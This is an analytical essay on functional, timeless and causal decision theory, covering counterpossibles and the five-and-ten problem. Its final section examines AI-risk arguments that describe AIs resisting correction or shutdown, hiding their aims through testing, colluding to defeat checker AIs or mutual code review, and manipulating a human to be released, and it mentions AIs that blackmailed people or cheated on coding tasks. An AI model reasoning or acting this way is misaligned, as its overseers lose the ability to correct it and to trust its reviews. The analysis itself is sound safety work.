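Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because people who follow it get more of what they want. They think it would be strange if some other theory were correct. MacAskill answers that the best theory for her depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed something else. In practice he would want her to use rough rules of thumb, since nobody can do the calculations these theories require.

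MacAskill suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares have described a good procedure for making decisions and mistaken it for a standard of what makes a decision right. He compares the distinction to chess, where checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly and needs other rules to guide her moves. CDT and EDT are supposed to be standards, so he thinks FDT may not be an alternative to them.

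*Cheating Death in Damascus* states in a footnote that FDT tells an agent which action to perform, not which algorithm to have. This makes FDT a direct rival to CDT, and it means that FDT's defenders can't dismiss Bomb by saying they only meant to recommend a disposition.

MacAskill proposes an alternative he calls global CDT, which uses causal expected utility to judge everything, including acts, rules and characters. A causal theorist could then say that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but that the right sort of person to be is a cooperator. Demski thinks this distinction clarifies the dispute without settling it. He points out that causal and evidential agents would often choose to have FDT guide their later decisions, whereas an FDT agent would choose to keep FDT. A causal agent would adopt only "son of CDT", though, not FDT itself.

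The two sides also measure a theory's performance differently. Demski judges a policy by its expected utility, calculated with the probabilities that define the problem before the agent sees anything. MacAskill objected that judging by earlier beliefs would have someone choose an avocado sandwich because she used to think she preferred avocado, even though she has since tasted both avocado and hummus and found that she prefers hummus. Demski answered that a policy can depend on what she learns, so even before she tastes anything, the best policy is to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to like.

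That resolves the sandwich case but not Bomb, because MacAskill can still ask why the probabilities from before the agent saw the bomb should matter to her now. Computer simulations can't settle this either. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, had the three theories compete and argued that FDT's potential for superiority is robust. Such a contest can show which type of agent prospers in a particular environment, but Schwarz already grants that selfish agents who follow FDT may prosper in some environments, and he still thinks they should pay the blackmailer.

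*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) offers a compromise in which people commit now to doing whatever they would have wanted to precommit to. Someone who has made this "great commitment" acts as FDT recommends but needn't claim that each act is rational. She takes the box containing the bomb out of loyalty to her past self. The author finds this framing useful but prefers the usual one.

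The compromise gives critics much of what they want, since they can agree that a commitment is useful and still call the resulting act irrational. But it doesn't fully replace FDT. If the predictor in Bomb died before the agent made her commitment and didn't foresee it, the commitment can't have affected the prediction. The author replies that nobody has predicted real people closely enough for this to matter. That is true, but it also means that real people will seldom need the commitment in a case like Bomb.

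### Climbing Olympus

Levinstein and Soares tried to avoid a stalemate over intuitions by choosing problems that they thought had clearer answers than Newcomb's. In Death on Olympus, Death has perfectly predicted where a traveller will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. The traveller can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk to the gods. The payoffs are:

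| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Climbing Olympus is worse than going to either city, wherever Death is. An agent who follows causal decision theory therefore goes to one of the cities, where he is certain to die and get 0. An agent who follows FDT climbs Olympus, meets Death there and gets 500.

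Many people will find the causal agent's choice absurd, since he knows he will get nothing. But a philosopher who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has already accepted this pattern of reasoning. Schwarz had complained that most causal decision theorists don't agree that CDT gets earlier examples of this sort wrong.

Levinstein and Soares also defend FDT against a case called Murder Lesion, in which someone is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. One person in five has a lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of the people without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. Two-thirds of shooters have the lesion, so the average payoff among shooters is about −17.

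In the version that Levinstein and Soares work out, FDT nonetheless recommends shooting. The lesion can't change the output of a fixed function, so where FDT controls the choice, the chance of having the lesion stays at 20%:

0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

They accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. That is reasonable, but a two-boxer gives much the same answer when asked why she isn't rich. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues similarly that, in a version of Newcomb's problem designed to be realistic, "Why ain'cha rich?" has equal force against FDT if it has any against CDT.

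### Does TDT escape?

TDT's advice in Bomb, as in the hitchhiker problem, depends on whether the agent holds fixed an observation that depends on her own computation. Yudkowsky left this open. TDT seems better placed than FDT to avoid the objection, because an agent who follows it takes account of what she sees. This is why she refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, but the coin toss there doesn't depend on her computation, whereas the bomb does, through the predictor's forecast.

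| | TDT, holding such observations fixed | TDT, letting them vary | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Takes Right | Takes Left | Takes Left |
| Blackmail for $1 | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Procreation | Has no children | Has children | Has children |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in town | Doesn't pay | Pays | Pays |

(The entries for Procreation assume that father and son run the same computation, which is doubtful if they had different information.)

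TDT can avoid the first three objections only by giving up its answer to the hitchhiker problem, which Yudkowsky counted among its successes. Bentham's Bulldog shows how close these cases are with an example in which a predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those who, thirty years later, would cut off a leg for no further benefit. This is the hitchhiker problem with a much greater sacrifice and no rescuer to be grateful to, and few people who would pay the driver would cut off the leg.

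The other objections apply to TDT on either reading. A timeless agent cooperates with her copy, which Schwarz also considers insane. She takes both boxes if the predictor looks only at nationality, so the objection about abrupt changes applies to her too. Yudkowsky also defended TDT by pointing to how well its followers do, so he needs to say which comparison matters.

### Reception

Schwarz did not think the journal had rejected the FDT paper because its authors were outsiders. He had recommended that they revise and resubmit it, but it had already been revised once. He complained that it neglected similar proposals by the philosophers Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, and criticised CDT and EDT without engaging with their best defenders. He noted that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, however, appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*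 in May 2020.

FDT gained some attention after publication but few supporters. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) mention FDT and cohesive decision theory, a related academic theory, as agreeing with EDT about Newcomb's problem. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still names EDT and CDT as the two most influential schools, with no consensus between them. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog claims that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. An earlier version of his post counted Levinstein as the one exception, which he later corrected. His claim is an impression and not the result of a survey, but nothing published since 2020 clearly contradicts it.

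The disagreement may partly be about what a decision theory is for. Bentham's Bulldog says that decision theories are about which choices are rational, not how to program an AI, the question that led Yudkowsky to the subject. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek takes up the connection to AI in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024). Kocurek favours CDT but sets aside the dispute over cases like Bomb, and examines whether an agent can make sense of supposing that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. Kocurek suggests that this problem is more likely to arise for a machine that can read its own source code than for a human.

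## Can "what if my computation had answered differently" be defined? 2015 to 2026

An agent who follows TDT or one of its successors has to suppose, for each option she doesn't take, that her computation returned an answer it could not have returned. Each supposition is a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

Logicians call this the principle of explosion, and the two calculators' multiplication can demonstrate it. Suppose that 678 × 987 were 669,168 instead of 669,186. The two numbers would then be equal, so subtracting one from the other would give 18 = 0. Dividing by 18 gives 1 = 0, and multiplying by a million gives 1,000,000 = 0. So if the product were different, a box containing a million dollars would be empty. A similar argument shows that it would hold two million.

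People don't reason like this in practice. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives the example of someone imagining how encryption on the internet would fail if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. This reasoning would still seem sensible after a proof that P and NP differ. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible premises *counterpossibles*, and the ones that matter to TDT are logical counterfactuals. People can evidently tell some good counterpossibles from bad ones, but a program would need an exact rule.

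### Five dollars or ten

The "five and ten problem" shows what can happen without such a rule. A program must take either $5 or $10, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and decides by searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. In a stripped-down version, it begins by looking for a proof of this statement:

*If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing.*

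If it finds a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The second half of the statement looks plainly false, so the search seems harmless. But the statement has a proof:

1. If the statement were provable, the program would find the proof and take the $5.
2. It would then get $5, so the first half would be true.
3. It would not take the $10. In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so the second half would be true as well.
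4. So if the statement is provable, it is true. The program's code is enough to prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, which also explains why two FairBots cooperate, the statement is therefore provable.

If the program can search for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5. It has made no logical error, and everything it has proved is true. The claim about the $10 is true only because the program acts on it by leaving the $10. Rationalists noticed such proofs early. The reference page *Ambient decision theory*, about a variant of UDT based on formal logic, lists a post by the user cousin_it on "self-fulfilling spurious proofs".

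The mistake is to compare choices using the "if" of classical logic. An "if" statement in that sense is true whenever its first part is false, so "if she jumps off the roof, she will fly" is true of someone who stays indoors.

### A safer order of search

Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that avoids the trap by considering the possible outcomes in order, from best to worst. For each one, it goes through the available actions and looks for a proof, using the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the action leads to that outcome. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

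In the five and ten problem, the procedure first searches for a proof that some action gets $10. It is easy to prove that taking the $10 does. There can't be a misleading proof that taking the $5 gets $10, because the program would act on it and receive $5, making the conclusion false, and the axioms of arithmetic prove no falsehoods. This argument doesn't rule out a misleading proof *against* an action, because the program would avoid that action and so never make the conclusion false. Searching from the best outcome downwards protects the program from such proofs.

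The procedure also cooperates with a copy of itself. Suppose the payoffs are 3 for a lone defector, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. The procedure first looks for a proof that some action gets 3. It finds none, because the copy always makes the same choice. It then finds a proof that cooperating gets 2. It doesn't need to be told where its copies are, because a proof about the final outcome covers every place where its code runs.

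No real program could carry out this search, because it requires knowing whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that, but they were troubled by how the procedure evaluates other programs. In their example, High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the program being evaluated has a single instruction, to choose Low. If the procedure checks Med before High, it names Med as the best option, because it follows from the axioms that the program never chooses Med, and therefore that if it chooses Med, it gets 3.

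This theory can't determine what a badly designed agent ought to have done, which a theory of rational choice should be able to do. It also has trouble when outcomes depend on chance. There may then be no proof that an action leads to any particular result, so the agent needs probabilities conditional on its program returning each answer, and this raises EDT's difficulty with actions that have probability zero.

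### Finding the copies

The other attempt uses diagrams like Yudkowsky's. Somebody has to find every place that depends on the agent's algorithm, even if a copy is written in a different programming language or its owner has scrambled the code to disguise it.

One might try writing the whole situation as a program and replacing each part that computes the agent's choice with the choice she is considering. If the rule covers only exact copies, an extra space in the code is enough to defeat it. If the rule allows the designer to rewrite the situation first, as any program that gives the same result, it permits too much. Suppose that the agent in fact takes the $5, and compare two descriptions of what she is paid:

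- Pay her whatever she takes.
- If she takes the $5, pay her $5. Otherwise pay her nothing.

Both programs return $5, so they are equivalent. But if we substitute "take the $10" in each, the first pays $10 and the second pays nothing. To prefer the first description, the designer must already know how the payment depends on the choice, which the rule was supposed to determine.

Partial copies are harder still. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs above, the agent averages 1.6 by cooperating and 1.4 by defecting. If the opponent matched her only 70% of the time, she would average 1.4 by cooperating and 1.6 by defecting. The diagram therefore has to show how strong the link is as well as where it exists. It is even less clear how to handle an opponent whose program never refers to the agent's but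 tends to reach similar conclusions, or one who relies on a rough model of how she thinks.

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares called the question of how to deduce such a diagram from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. The other theories require less. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, an evidential agent needs only records of what similar agents did and what they got. A causal agent needs something like a clinical trial, in which an outsider assigns acts at random and the predictor can't foresee the assignments. Nobody can run the equivalent trial for FDT, because the experimenter would have to change the result of a calculation, such as the value of 678 × 987.

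In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares say that a full statement of FDT will require a theory of how similar two algorithms are, although the classic problems, where the similarity is usually stipulated, don't need one. In other problems, even two agents who both follow FDT may not be similar enough.

In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) gives an example in which each of 1,000 agents can pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1,000,000. Volunteers get nothing back. If the agents are identical, they all volunteer or none do, so none should. But suppose each has a serial number and chooses a policy covering every number before taking her own into account. A policy such as "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does" is then worth just under $999,000 to each of them on average.

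There are 1,000 equally good policies of this kind, and FDT does not specify how to choose between them. Identical programs will choose the same one. But suppose agent 1 breaks ties in favour of the highest number, agent 1,000 breaks them in favour of the lowest, and everyone else does one or the other. Then nobody volunteers and nobody gets anything, although every agent has followed FDT. A commenter wondered whether the agents should choose at random instead. If each volunteered with a probability of about 0.7%, they would average roughly $992,000, which is nearly as good, and they would not have to agree about serial numbers. But they would all still need to arrive at a similar probability.

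### Whose algorithm?

Yudkowsky and Soares regarded reliance on counterpossibles as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Kocurek argues that most human beings can avoid them. People who say that the prime minister could have been a woman usually mean that a different person could have held the office, not that the man who holds it could have been female. "My algorithm" is ambiguous in the same way. It can refer to the particular function that describes how the agent decides, or to whichever function she happens to use. On the second reading, "if my algorithm had recommended one box" means that she might have been running a different algorithm, which is possible.

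Kocurek thinks this reading is arguably enough to get FDT's usual answers to Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. The impossible reading matters only to an agent who is sure which function she uses and stays sure while imagining that the function returned something else. A person might become that sure after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, and a machine might do so by reading its own code.

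A prisoner's dilemma against a copy is not on that list, and the second reading doesn't settle whether my copy would have been running a different algorithm too if I had been. MacDermott and colleagues show that this question can be taken in two ways. In their version, both players have the same source code, which a computer has to translate into a working policy. An agent could imagine the code translating differently on only one player's machine, which leaves the other player unchanged, or translating differently everywhere, which changes both. An agent who imagines the first change defects, and one who imagines the second cooperates. FDT requires the second. MacDermott and colleagues describe it as changing an abstract "logical" variable, which brings back the original difficulty.

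Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable even when an agent can't avoid counterpossibles. Schwarz had worried that someone who supposes a statement is both true and false seems to give a probability of 1 to both the statement and its denial, while the rules of probability require the two to add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the agent may be using "not" in an unusual way when she imagines the impossible, but the theorist who describes her beliefs doesn't have to. The theorist can keep the ordinary rules by treating the agent's "not" as a different word from the theorist's own.

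Kocurek then suggests that imagining something impossible is like temporarily changing what words mean. To imagine that 678 × 987 is 669,168, a person imagines that "×" stands for a slightly different operation, then works out what would be true. She could choose from a vast number of operations, and Kocurek acknowledges that this is not a complete theory. He suggests, among other things, that machines could learn through ordinary training which ways of reasoning about counterpossibles bring the most utility in typical situations. That might produce a useful machine, but it would give little assurance about unusual situations, which were the reason MIRI's researchers wanted a definition.

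### What to cut and what to forget

Even with a correct diagram, a designer would have to decide two things about what "setting" the agent's output means. The first is whether to cut the links into the output, as Pearl does when he sets a variable, or leave them in place and treat the output as evidence about its causes. The second is how to handle observations that depend on the output.

Under ordinary CDT the second decision makes no difference. The effects of an act are in the future, so the agent can't have observed any of them. But it matters to the hitchhiker at the cash machine, who can either hold fixed the fact that she is in town or forget it while she compares her options:

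| | Keeps observations that depend on her output | Forgets them |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the links into her output | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| Leaves those links in place | Doesn't pay (this is EDT) | Pays |

An agent in the left-hand column would pay only if she had separately committed to the policy that looked best beforehand. An agent who forgets will pay even without cutting the links. But if she leaves them in place, her own output may be evidence about her genes, so she loses the simple argument for chewing the gum.

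It may be possible to draw the diagram itself from patterns of correlation. Mathematical facts can show the same patterns as physical events, as long as the observer is unsure of them. But once she has done the multiplication, she is certain of what both calculators will show, and there is no correlation left to study. She would need to recover her earlier uncertainty. A logical inductor might make this possible. This procedure, which MIRI researchers published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them step by step as it computes. A designer could read the correlations from an early step, while it is still uncertain.

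Another idea is to call two facts dependent if having an argument for one makes it easier to write an argument for the other. This definition would work even for someone who already knew both facts, but it is not yet known whether the resulting diagrams match people's sense of what depends on what.

Both ideas face the problem that several diagrams can fit the same correlations, as in the gum case. A larger diagram usually narrows the possibilities. Knowing which physical event came first also narrows them, but mathematical facts have no order in time.

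An agent who forgets only the observations that depend on her output, and otherwise learns from experience in the normal way, can also count the same thing twice. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a volunteer to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she never remembers an earlier waking. Suppose that on each waking they offer her a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. Many philosophers think that when she wakes she should give tails a probability of two-thirds, because tails leads to twice as many wakings. If she also reasons that her decision settles what she does on both of them, she calculates:

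2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3 = $0.33

She accepts, but over the whole experiment the bet is worth 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $3, an expected loss of 50 cents. She has counted the second waking twice, once in the probability and again in the winnings. EDT has the same fault. The usual fix is that she doesn't revise her probabilities on waking, but this removes much of the appeal of a theory that lets her learn normally.

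She will also refuse to pay in a version of counterfactual mugging where Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. The digit doesn't depend on her output, so she doesn't forget it. To pay, she would have to set aside a mathematical fact she knows. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* points out that this is much stranger than setting aside the result of a coin toss. Someone who believes that all possible worlds are real can think of the heads world as existing somewhere, but pi has the same digits in every possible world.

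### Is there anything to define?

In October 2026 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued that the search for a definition can't succeed. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, written as jessicata (2026), she compared FDT to the plan of the mice in the fable, who agree that the cat should wear a bell but have no way to put it on. She criticizes the formula in the 2017 paper, but exempts TDT, UDT and a version of EDT that accounts for logical uncertainty.

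Her argument begins with a mathematical theory strong enough to prove every true statement of the form "this program, given this input, stops and returns that answer". The standard axioms of arithmetic are sufficient. A "computational logical counterfactual" supposes that some such fact is otherwise, for example that a program returns one answer when it really returns another. The argument then has three steps:

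1. FDT needs counterfactuals of this kind.
2. They don't exist, because the question of what would follow from them is not well posed.
3. So FDT is ill-defined, and nobody can formalise it adequately.

jessicata also defends a weaker claim, that the problem is difficult, impossible or ill-posed, and is philosophical in any case. Yudkowsky and Soares had described the difficulty in one part of their paper as "technical rather than philosophical". jessicata seems to be right on this point. The mathematical theory already proves what the program returns, so adding a different answer makes the theory inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves every statement. To avoid this, one has to give up part of the theory, but arithmetic doesn't determine which part. For example, it doesn't determine whether 679 × 987 would also change if 678 × 987 were different, or whether the same multiplication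 in Roman numerals would. The choice therefore needs some basis other than arithmetic.

An earlier post, *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, illustrates the difficulty with a robot that has learned that its source code is a program called A. The robot believes it can do either X or Y, and it does X. Later it simulates A and finds that A returns X given what the robot had observed. If the robot asks what would have happened if it had done Y, it has to imagine that A returned something else. On Kocurek's second reading, the robot's code would not have been A. This avoids the problem, but the robot then has to disregard what it has learned about its code.

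Defenders of FDT often reply to such objections that CDT has the same problem. If the laws of physics are deterministic, a causal agent who imagines acting differently is also imagining something that could not have happened. However, physics provides a clear method for working out the consequences of such a change. For example, one can change the position of a single ball on a pool table and apply the laws of motion from there. Arithmetic has no physical state to change in this way. An engineer could tamper with the calculator in Mongolia halfway through the multiplication, but the one on Neptune would still show 669,186. A causal agent reasons the same way about her copy, whose answer stays the same when she imagines changing her own.

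A better reply might start from computability theory, where mathematicians ask what a computer could do if it could solve a problem that no computer can solve, and prove some answers right and others wrong. They imagine a machine with an extra device, called an oracle, that supplies the solutions, and the theory of such machines is consistent. So people can sometimes replace an impossible supposition with a well-defined one, but nobody has yet found such a replacement for "my algorithm returns the other answer".

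A month after jessicata's essay, transhumanist_atom_understander (2026) posted a parable on LessWrong, *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*, that suggests where to look for a definition. A robot launches pizzas between asteroids and promises to use the shortest route. A customer sues after an hour-long delivery and shows the judge a simulation in which a different launch takes 15 minutes. The robot objects that the simulation is unrealistic because it leaves out the robot. It argues that in a complete simulation its programming never lets it choose the other route, so there is no fact about how long that route would have taken. The judge rules for the customer. The other delivery robots also plan with the limited simulation, because in the complete one they see only themselves starting a simulation.

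An agent can compare her options with a model that omits her own decision-making and treats her choice as an input. This works well in the pizza example, because nothing else in the asteroid belt depends on how the robot thinks. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast does depend on how the agent thinks. If she omits herself from the model and keeps the forecast fixed, she is following CDT. To follow FDT, she has to feed the same input into the forecast and everything else that depends on her algorithm, so she still has to find the copies of it.

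TDT seems to be in the same position, even though jessicata exempts it, because a timeless agent also sets the output of her computation to values it doesn't have. Some versions of UDT avoid this by having the agent treat her output as something she doesn't yet know and ask how likely each outcome is given each possible output. Like the observer who hasn't done the multiplication, she can then consider each possibility without contradicting anything she knows.

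But relying on probabilities in this way brings back EDT's problem with XOR blackmail. Suppose that an agent, before she has thought about policies, discovers a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Like the homeowner who pays the blackmailer, she burns the money because doing so is evidence that she won't die soon. To justify keeping the $10, she needs to show that her death doesn't depend on her choice, which is what a diagram of logical dependence was supposed to let her do.

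## Which arguments for AI risk depend on the theory, 2022 to 2026

If nobody can define the counterfactuals that TDT and its successors need, any argument that relies on those theories has a gap in it. The best-known argument that AI will kill everyone doesn't rely on them. One can check this by going through its steps and asking whether each would still hold for a machine that follows CDT. (For safety, what matters is how machines will actually choose, whichever theory philosophers ought to accept.)

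### The main case

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who argue against the thesis in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, summarize it as the claim that future AIs trained with methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours. Once these AIs are more powerful than people, according to the thesis, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced a taste for ice cream that nobody could easily have predicted. They add that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, but the methods must work the first time on an AI that is strong enough to do so.

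The argument has roughly five steps:

| Step | What it rests on | Does it fail if the AI follows CDT? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will build AI far more capable than people | The pace of AI research | No |
| Training will not give it the preferences its makers intended | How training shapes a network | No |
| It will seek resources and resist interference | Both help with almost any goal | No, because both cause more of what it wants |
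| It will be able to defeat humanity | Its abilities compared with ours | No |
| Its makers will get only one chance | Tests on weaker AIs may mislead them | No, because a causal AI can have reason to hide its aims |

Only the third step is directly about choice. Suppose an AI wants to make paperclips and expects to make 1,000 if its operators leave it alone, but only 100 if it lets them correct its goals. If it resists, it has an even chance of making the 1,000 or being shut down and making none. It can therefore expect an average of 500 paperclips from resisting and 100 from submitting. Resisting is the better choice under CDT, EDT and TDT alike, because the AI needs only to predict the effects of its acts, and the calculation involves no copy or predictor.

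The AI would do better to submit if its chance of success were below 10%. An AI that expected to grow stronger would also have a reason to behave well until then, since its makers would retrain it if it openly resisted. An AI that follows causal decision theory could therefore pass its tests and still be dangerous. It might also rewrite its decision rule, as Yudkowsky expected in 2008, but that would give it no reason to change its goals.

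Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the AI company Mechanize, mostly attack the second and fifth steps. They point out that evolution could shape human motives only through the genome, which contains nothing a person learns during her life. Training adjusts every parameter of a network directly, so they compare it to how people learn from their surroundings. For example, someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. They also doubt there is a sharp line between AIs too weak to resist control and AIs strong enough to kill everyone. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, in which engineers can find faults and fix them.

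Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI systems that blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler, and attribute them to alien drives. Barnett and colleagues' most general objection is that people do all these things too, and that a theory compatible with every observation predicts nothing. This is a fair criticism of the word "alien", but an AI with ordinary human vices and far more than human power could also be dangerous. The two sides disagree about how training works and how much warning people will get, so settling the argument over Newcomb's problem would not bring them closer.

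Forecasts of when such AI will arrive, which bear on the first step, don't depend on the theory either. They depend on how quickly AI is improving and how much it can help with AI research. An AI that followed causal decision theory could speed up that research just as well as one that followed TDT. Even if the work requires thousands of AIs to cooperate, whoever runs them can give them instructions and let them read one another's results.

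### Would AIs side with one another?

Yudkowsky and Soares's case assumes some cooperation among AIs. According to Barnett and colleagues, an appendix to their book responds to the suggestion that AI may improve slowly by describing people who try to enslave young dragons. In this comparison, however slowly the dragons grow up, the adults will nod to one another and burn their owners.

AIs that all want the same thing need only a signal to coordinate. Two copies of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, no matter who makes them, are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because anything that helps one helps the other. They might still have to agree on who does what, but agents that follow causal decision theory can do that by talking. Coordination is harder when the AIs want different things and each would gain by betraying the others.

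Yudkowsky took up that case in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He argued that if 20 superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, they would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. People couldn't join these agreements, partly because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He also rejected the idea of keeping AIs safe by having them check one another, because he thought AIs able to reason about each other's code could probably act as a single agent.

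In an example from the edited version on MIRI's website, one AI secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and its operators ask it to design microscopic machinery. A second AI, which secretly wants paperclips, checks the design for dangers. The first AI commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through.

To see what the commitment adds, suppose that the universe is worth 100 to either AI and that the operators reward the checker with 1 for reporting a fault:

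| | Designer gets | Checker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Checker reports the fault | 0 | 1 |
| Checker approves, and the designer keeps everything | 100 | 0 |
| Checker approves, and the designer shares | 50 | 50 |

This is Parfit's hitchhiker again, with the designer as the traveller and the checker as the driver. Once the design has gone through, a designer that follows causal decision theory has no reason to share. A checker that can foresee this reports the fault and takes its reward of 1. A designer that follows FDT shares, because the checker approved the design only after working out that it would share. Both AIs then get 50. If the checker were a person who couldn't read the designer's code, the two couldn't make this bargain. So this version does rely on a logical decision theory.

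Yudkowsky immediately offered a second version of the catastrophe, for readers who prefer one "without any logical decision theory". In this version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its design, and a clever enough checker can see that this new AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker. The designer then has no promise to keep later. Including the code causes the checker to approve, so a designer that follows causal decision theory includes it and gets 50 instead of nothing.

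There is also a third, simpler way. A causal designer that knows the checker is about to inspect it can first rewrite itself so that it will share. The rewrite causes the approval, just as a traveller with a binding device could use it before the driver looked at her face. FDT would make the rewrite unnecessary, and would also help if the inspection had already happened. In most situations that worry Yudkowsky, the AIs could talk, rewrite themselves and inspect each other again, so his conclusion doesn't depend on his theory.

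The argument that AIs could cooperate with each other depends on their being able to bind themselves and to recognise when others have done so. This is a demanding requirement, and it fits awkwardly with the second step of the main case for AI risk, which is that nobody can reliably give an AI the goals they intend. If that is true, an AI may be unable to build a successor that will divide the universe as agreed, and the other AIs may be unable to confirm that it would. Yudkowsky can reply that superintelligences would be much better at this than people are. But there might be a long period in which AIs are clever enough to be dangerous and still can't trust each other.

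More ordinary kinds of cooperation would still be possible in that period. AIs that expect to deal with each other many times can exchange favours in small steps and stop if one cheats. They could also sign contracts, but if human courts enforced them, the AIs would have some reason to keep human institutions running. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* starts from a similar world, in which several companies have AIs of about the same ability, or one company runs several as a safety measure. As the title suggests, one can argue for such an alliance without an unusual theory of choice.

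None of this shows that the AIs would exclude people. An AI that uses causal decision theory would trade with people as long as they owned chips and power stations that it couldn't get more easily another way. Whether the alliance excludes people depends mainly on how much they have to offer and how easily the AIs could take it.

Decision theory could matter when copies of one model check each other and each cares only about its own results. Suppose two copies each write a program with a hidden flaw, then review each other's program with no way to communicate. A copy gets 4 points if its own flaw isn't reported and 1 point for reporting the other's, so each gets 4 if both stay silent and 1 if both report. A copy that follows causal decision theory reports, because reporting adds 1 to its score whatever the other does. A copy that follows TDT stays silent, because it expects the other to do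 the same. A company that relied on this kind of review would be safer with causal AIs. But if both copies wanted the flaws to survive for the sake of a common goal, causal copies would stay silent too and would be no safer.

### Could people bargain for their lives?

People have also used these theories to argue that a hostile AI might spare humanity. The simplest version is that an AI following a logical decision theory would be cooperative by nature and would leave people a few stars. Soares rejected this in 2022. An agent that follows FDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem because it gets more money that way. If someone filled box B without regard to what the agent would do, the agent would take both boxes. An AI that wanted paperclips would cooperate only when that got it more paperclips, and otherwise it would turn people into paperclips.

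The natural response is to offer it something. Suppose a woman has the AI locked in a box and will release it in return for half the universe. Let *k* be the probability that she releases an AI that would keep this promise, and *b* the probability that she releases one that would break it. The AI compares:

- Keep the promise: *k* × ½ of the universe
- Break it: *b* × all of the universe

It should keep its promise only if *k* is more than twice *b*. In an example from Soares, she looks at the code, puts the chance that the AI is honest at 50%, and reasons that an even chance of half the universe is better than she can expect from the next AI. She would then release an honest AI and a dishonest one equally readily, so the AI has no reason to be honest. (He actually expected the AI to manipulate her into opening the box, in which case it wouldn't need to make a deal.)

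She could ask for only a fraction *f* of the universe, in which case the AI should keep its promise when *k*(1 − *f*) is greater than *b*. For a single star system, *f* is about one part in 10²⁴, so she would need to be only very slightly better than chance at spotting honest AIs. Soares answered that a superintelligence could later study exactly how she had made her decision. If she had looked in the wrong place, it could become certain enough of this to ignore even a chance that small, which is about the same as 80 coin tosses all landing heads.

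This bargain does depend on a logical decision theory, since a causal AI would keep everything once it was out, whatever *k* and *b* were. A written contract wouldn't help, because no court could enforce it against an AI that controlled the universe. Soares's best point is that the theory isn't enough either, because the woman must also be able to tell what an alien mind will do in the distant future and specify what she wants without leaving it a loophole. Someone who could do both could probably build a friendly AI and wouldn't need to bargain with a hostile one.

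Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, accepted most of Soares's arguments but thought he had missed a better proposal. Humanity might succeed in building a friendly AI and go on to control much of the universe. It could then spend a small part of its wealth on the following plan:

1. People run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI, realistic enough to fool a young AI.
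2. In some of these, a hostile AI takes over.
3. If it leaves people alive and free, and rewrites itself so that it will never harm them, the simulators give it ten real planets.
4. If it harms them, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a computer to run on.

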